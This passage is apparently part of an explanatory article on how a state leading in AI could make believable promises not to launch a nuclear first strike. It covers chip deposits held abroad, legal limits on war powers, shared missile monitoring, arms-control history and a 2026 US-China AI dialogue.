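They also expect the two sides to want different promises. A leader would prefer to promise only that it will not undermine its rival's nuclear deterrent, because it could then keep its lead in AI. A lagging state might insist on limits to the lead itself while it still has bargaining power. If it accepts the narrower promise, it may be too weak to demand another when a new threat appears.

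*Demonstrating Restraint* examines how a leader could make such promises believable. Merely spending money on reassurance does not work well, because an aggressive government would spend it too, then attack once it had a decisive advantage. A deposit that the leader loses if it attacks is more promising. For instance, the leader could keep many of its AI chips in a third country and use them remotely in peacetime. The third country would seize or destroy the chips if the leader struck first.

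If the leader had a 90% chance of destroying the whole arsenal and the island were worth 500, it would expect to gain 340 by attacking. The deposit would therefore have to exceed 340 to remove the temptation. If AI later made the leader ten times richer, it might barely notice losing the deposit, which the paper calls the power shift problem. Governments also change, and the United States left both the 1972 missile-defence treaty and Open Skies under presidents who had not signed them.

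American law could make a first strike harder to order, for example by requiring the president to consult Congress beforehand, but its effect would depend on the wording. *Demonstrating Restraint* points out that an earlier war powers bill covered combat by members of the armed forces lasting more than a week. An attack by autonomous weapons that ended in an hour might not be covered.

These measures do not have to be perfect to prevent a first strike. In the earlier example, the lagging state fired first only if it thought an attack was more than 60% likely. If the measures lowered its estimate from 65% to 55%, it would wait, even though it still distrusted the leader.

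Shared monitoring could lower that estimate by giving the lagging state a better view of the leader's forces. Schelling similarly advised buying a nervous rival a better warning system. The United States and Russia agreed in 2000 to set up a joint centre in Moscow for exchanging data on missile launches, but it never opened. A lagging state would also worry that a leader with much better AI could fake the data. It would have more confidence in data from sensors at the leader's bomber and missile bases if it owned the sensors or a third country operated them. These sensors would not expose the leader's submarines, so the leader could accept them without giving up its ability to retaliate.

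### Why a leader might accept

A leading state has most to gain from restraint if its rival would otherwise put missiles on hair-trigger alert, making an accidental war more likely. An agreement could also limit the number of weapons the rival builds in response. If the leading state expects its lead to fade, as Eisenhower's advisers did in 1955, it has a reason to negotiate the rules while it is ahead.

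But a leader that restrained itself would lose bargaining power and some ability to limit damage in a war. Governments are more willing to give up a capability when they doubt it would work. The United States accepted strict limits on missile defence in 1972, when its system was expensive and unlikely to stop a large Soviet attack. It abandoned them in 2002, when it wanted defences against smaller arsenals and Russia was much weaker than the Soviet Union had been. This suggests that a leader would be least willing to restrain itself when its rival had the most reason to fear an attack.

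Kimball urged Trump and Xi to begin talks on nuclear risks and military AI at their September 2026 summit in Washington. After the summit, the United States announced a channel for AI incidents and a "Super Intelligence Dialogue", according to Axios and Reuters. China called the dialogue the "China-U.S. AI Dialogue", and the next exchange was due by November. An incident channel could help one government explain why its AI agent had entered the other's military network, but it would not limit the tracking of missile trucks or submarines. To negotiate such limits, each government would have to discuss abilities it keeps secret.
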